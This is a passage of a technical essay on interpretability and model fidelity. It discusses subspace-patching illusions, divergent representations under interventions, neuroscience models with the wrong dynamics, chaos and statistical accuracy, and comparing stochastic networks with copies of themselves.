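Interventions are supposed to separate mechanisms that outputs can't. But an intervention can also get the expected result by an unexpected route, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. They study *subspace patching*, which overwrites only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. With a for the activation on the current input, a′ for the activation on another input, and v for a direction of length 1,

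patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

A toy network with three hidden units shows the problem. The units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is x. The third unit carries the signal. The first is *disconnected* because nothing later uses it, and the second is *dormant* because it is always zero.

Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction stored x, but the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries x to the output. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected first unit and reached the output through the dormant second unit.

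Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They patched between prompts that differ only in which name comes first. Overwriting all of one MLP layer's activations never changed the predicted name, but patching a single direction in that layer, found by optimisation, reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they kept only the part of the direction that the layer's output weights respond to. A direction found the same way in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, which reversed it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same restriction. The team regards the residual-stream direction as a real feature and the MLP direction as an illusion.

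Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Atticus Geiger is an author on both sides.) They make three main objections:

- **The MLP result is weak.** The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they call a failure to find any relevant structure. A large relative cut in the lead can leave every prediction unchanged if the lead was small.
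- **A second experiment, on factual recall, overfits.** It trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only encode "return this answer".
- **The test rejects good directions.** In the toy network, patching the third unit from 5 into 1 also gives 5. After the restriction, the output is 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains, although everyone accepts that this unit carries the signal.

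The 20% figure depends on how the directions are scaled. Restricting a direction shortens it, and the reply's calculation doesn't rescale it. Under that version of the test, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the accepted one. The reply says the original code rescales the restricted directions to length 1. With that rescaling, both directions keep 100% of their effect, because the toy network has only one output. The reply says rescaling would increase the loss of effect, but here it removes the loss. Either way, the test doesn't single out the suspect direction in this network, which supports the objection even if the 20% figure doesn't.

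*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the longer version of the original paper, acknowledges that such directions are in some sense a necessity of linear algebra, but still finds the lost effect a convincing reason for suspicion. Some of the disagreement is about what the patch is evidence for. The suspect patch correctly shows what an edit will do, but it tells us very little about how the network handles ordinary inputs, because it works through a unit that is always zero on those inputs.

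In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless mismatches from what they call pernicious ones. Both patches in the toy network produce hidden values that never occur naturally, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5). The first is pernicious because it activates a hidden pathway. The second is harmless for claims about the output, because the mismatch is in a unit that nothing uses. Whether a mismatch is harmful depends on the claim. They also measured how far three common kinds of intervention move activations from their natural distribution, and all three exceeded the baseline distance between natural samples.

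### Models that fit recordings with the wrong dynamics

Neuroscientists have tested for this problem by recording from artificial circuits whose workings they know. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built two networks that add up a signal over time. One is a *line attractor*, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself at whatever level it has reached. The other is a chain that holds the signal only by passing it from one pattern to the next. The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a model with five state variables to each set of recordings.

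Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors. In each, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, and an earlier study required only a factor of two to call a model a line attractor. The cause was the models' small size, so the problem is relevant to any simplified model. A chain needs many stages to hold a memory for long, and a model with five variables can't contain them. It can only produce a long memory with a pattern that sustains itself, which was the wrong mechanism here.

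In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show how much a perturbation can reveal. They simulated two circuits, each with two brain areas, A and B, that are either both active or both quiet in a trial. In one circuit A drives B, and in the other each area drives the other, but the recordings are almost identical. The team fitted two networks, a generic recurrent one and one with biological constraints, such as neurons that either only excite or only inhibit others. Both networks generate whole trials from their own activity, so this was already a free-running test.

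On ordinary trials from the one-way circuit, the generic network was slightly closer to the truth than the constrained network, at a distance of 0.16 against 0.19. When the team perturbed area B, the generic network's distance rose to 1.15 and the constrained network's to only 0.25. The 1.15 is very uncertain (plus or minus 1.07), but the averages over both circuits, 1.19 for the generic network and 0.26 for the constrained one, differ clearly. The generic network also mispredicted the change in how often the areas became active by an average of 48.5 percentage points, against 7 for the constrained network. The team found the same reversal in recordings from mice.

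*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in a simulated zebrafish. An unconstrained model mostly failed to capture the input that one group of neurons gets from another, and relied instead on activity circulating within the group. When the researchers pushed the model to an extreme state and let it settle, it oscillated where the simulated circuit didn't. A model given the possible connections, but not their strengths, recovered the right pattern.

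Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, suggest that checking whether a model contains the right internal quantities isn't enough to avoid the problem. They trained models on simulated current and voltage from the classic equations for a nerve cell, which also contain three hidden variables called gates. After training, they fitted a formula that reads the gates from the model's internal state and the voltage. When the experimenter set the voltage, the formula recovered the fastest gate with an R² above 0.99, but the model's rates of change for that gate agreed poorly with the true equations. The high R² is also less impressive given that voltage alone gave 0.976.

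Part of the error in a gate's rate of change is the error in its value divided by its time constant. If the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the value contributes an error of 0.1 per millisecond to the rate. Errors in the learned rule can add to this or cancel it. So a model can contain the right hidden quantities and still update them by the wrong rule.

### When exact trajectories are the wrong target

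False failures are easiest to see in a *chaotic* system, one in which small differences grow exponentially although the trajectory stays bounded. A standard example is the rule

x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t))

for numbers between 0 and 1. A small gap between two trajectories doubles at each step on average, so a gap of one in a million reaches the size of the whole range after about 20 steps. From then on, the trajectories are as different as two unrelated ones. If a copy has exactly the right rule but starts a millionth away, its later values have an R² of −1, worse than always guessing the average.

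The two trajectories still share the long-run distribution that almost every starting point leads to. Both spend a third of the time below 0.25 and about 6.4% above 0.99, and a copy should be compared on statistics like these. A copy can predict single steps very well and still fail this test. Replacing 4 with 3.83 gives a one-step R² of about 0.995, but in the long run the copy cycles through three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. It fails on the second statistic because it never exceeds 0.99. It would pass on the first alone, since it happens to spend a third of its time below 0.25.

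Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) use the Lorenz system, three equations that describe convection in the atmosphere, as their main example in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* They trained three types of network on 10,000 points from the system, to match either its outputs alone or both its outputs and derivatives. One network trained on outputs alone had an average error below 5% on test points but produced trajectories unlike almost all real ones.

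The team compared long-run behaviour by measuring how far the copy's distribution of states would have to move to match the true one. They also compared *Lyapunov exponents*, the average rates at which tiny gaps between states grow or shrink in different directions.

| Network | Distribution error, outputs only | With derivatives | Exponent error, outputs only | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
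| Ordinary layers | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual network | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The ordinary network trained on outputs got the growth rate approximately right, at about 0.9, but not the rate at which gaps shrink in the stable direction. A copy can therefore be about as unpredictable as the original and still end up in the wrong places. The explanation draws on *shadowing*, a classical result for an idealised class of chaotic systems. If the copy's values and derivatives are both close enough to the original's, then for every trajectory of the original, the copy has a trajectory that starts from a slightly different point and stays close to it forever.

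Most control loops aren't meant to be chaotic, and for a car that should stay in its lane, a growing gap between the copy's path and the network's is a real failure. The earlier check, which compares pairs of the network's own runs from slightly different starts, shows which case applies. If the runs converge, it's fair to expect the copy to match the network's trajectories. If they separate, the copy shouldn't have to stay closer to the network than the network's own runs stay to each other.

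### Comparing a network with itself

Counting matches can also mislead when a network samples its choices. Suppose a network chooses the left lane with probability 0.7 and the right lane with probability 0.3. Two independent runs of the network agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a perfect copy also agrees with it 58% of the time. A copy that always goes left agrees with it 70% of the time, so counting matches would rank this faulty copy above a perfect one.

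To correct for this, one also has to measure how often each model disagrees with itself:

excess = 2 × (network against copy) − (network against network) − (copy against copy)

For the perfect copy this is 2 × 0.42 − 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. For the copy that always goes left it is 2 × 0.30 − 0.42 − 0 = 0.18. At a single state, researchers can usually read the probabilities directly and calculate a KL divergence instead. The self-comparison is more useful for whole runs, which have too many possible outcomes to list. There, researchers would replace "disagree" with a difference in something that matters, such as the length of the answer or the time a car spends outside its lane. A result of zero then means that the two models have the same distribution of that quantity, though they may still differ in other ways.

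Detecting a difference in how often rare events occur takes many runs. If the network leaves its lane on 2% of drives and the copy on 4%, it takes about 1,100 drives with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same random numbers can reduce the noise, but it helps less once their runs have diverged.

### Predicting behaviour and finding causes

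For some purposes, an explanation only needs to predict how the network behaves in use. A company that wants to know how often its cars will leave their lanes on their usual roads needs an explanation that predicts that rate correctly. If the explanation gets the mechanism wrong, that does no harm as long as the roads and cars stay the same. An advantage of this standard is that we can test whether an explanation meets it without settling what a mechanism is.

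People usually want explanations in order to change something or to judge situations they haven't seen, which is a reason to demand more than closed-loop agreement. Olah worries about unfaithful transcoders because one that uses a different mechanism from the original model may generalise differently. Park and colleagues, who want brain models to work in a closed loop, argue that a black box that only reproduces behaviour is not enough. They also accept that several dynamical explanations may fit the same evidence, and that finding criteria for fidelity beyond output accuracy is still an open problem.

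How much of the network's mechanism a simplified model must capture depends on what will change. Predicting how the network would drive a heavier car requires a model that responds to the car's movements as the network does, but the model's internal workings don't matter. Repairing a fault by editing the network requires a model that is right about the part being edited and whatever that part affects. Ruling out a behaviour that no test has triggered would require a model that is right about the mechanism quite generally, since there are no runs to check it against. Good predictions alone don't establish even that the model responds as the network does, as the gap between prediction and attribution in full-sized language models showed.

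Interventions during a run can test behaviour and mechanism together. Take the network that estimates wind from the car's movement, and a new simplified model that claims it reads the last gust from the swaying of trees:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − (the wind seen in the trees)

In any wind, the two estimates are equal, so the trajectories are identical. If the car gets a single sideways push of 0.1 in still air, the network treats the push as wind and steers by −0.15, which takes the car to −0.05, on the other side of the centre. The trees haven't moved, so the simplified model steers by only −0.05, which takes the car to +0.05. The side of the centre the car is on after this correction shows which estimate the network uses.

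One can do the same inside the network by overwriting its wind estimate partway through a drive, making the matching change in the simplified model, and letting both continue. If the runs are random, one compares how much the event rates change in each, using repeated runs of the network as the baseline. The edit should be no larger than changes that occur naturally, or it may activate a dormant pathway. Quantities that the edit should not affect are also worth recording, since some of Erramilli's edits aimed at one hidden state also changed another.
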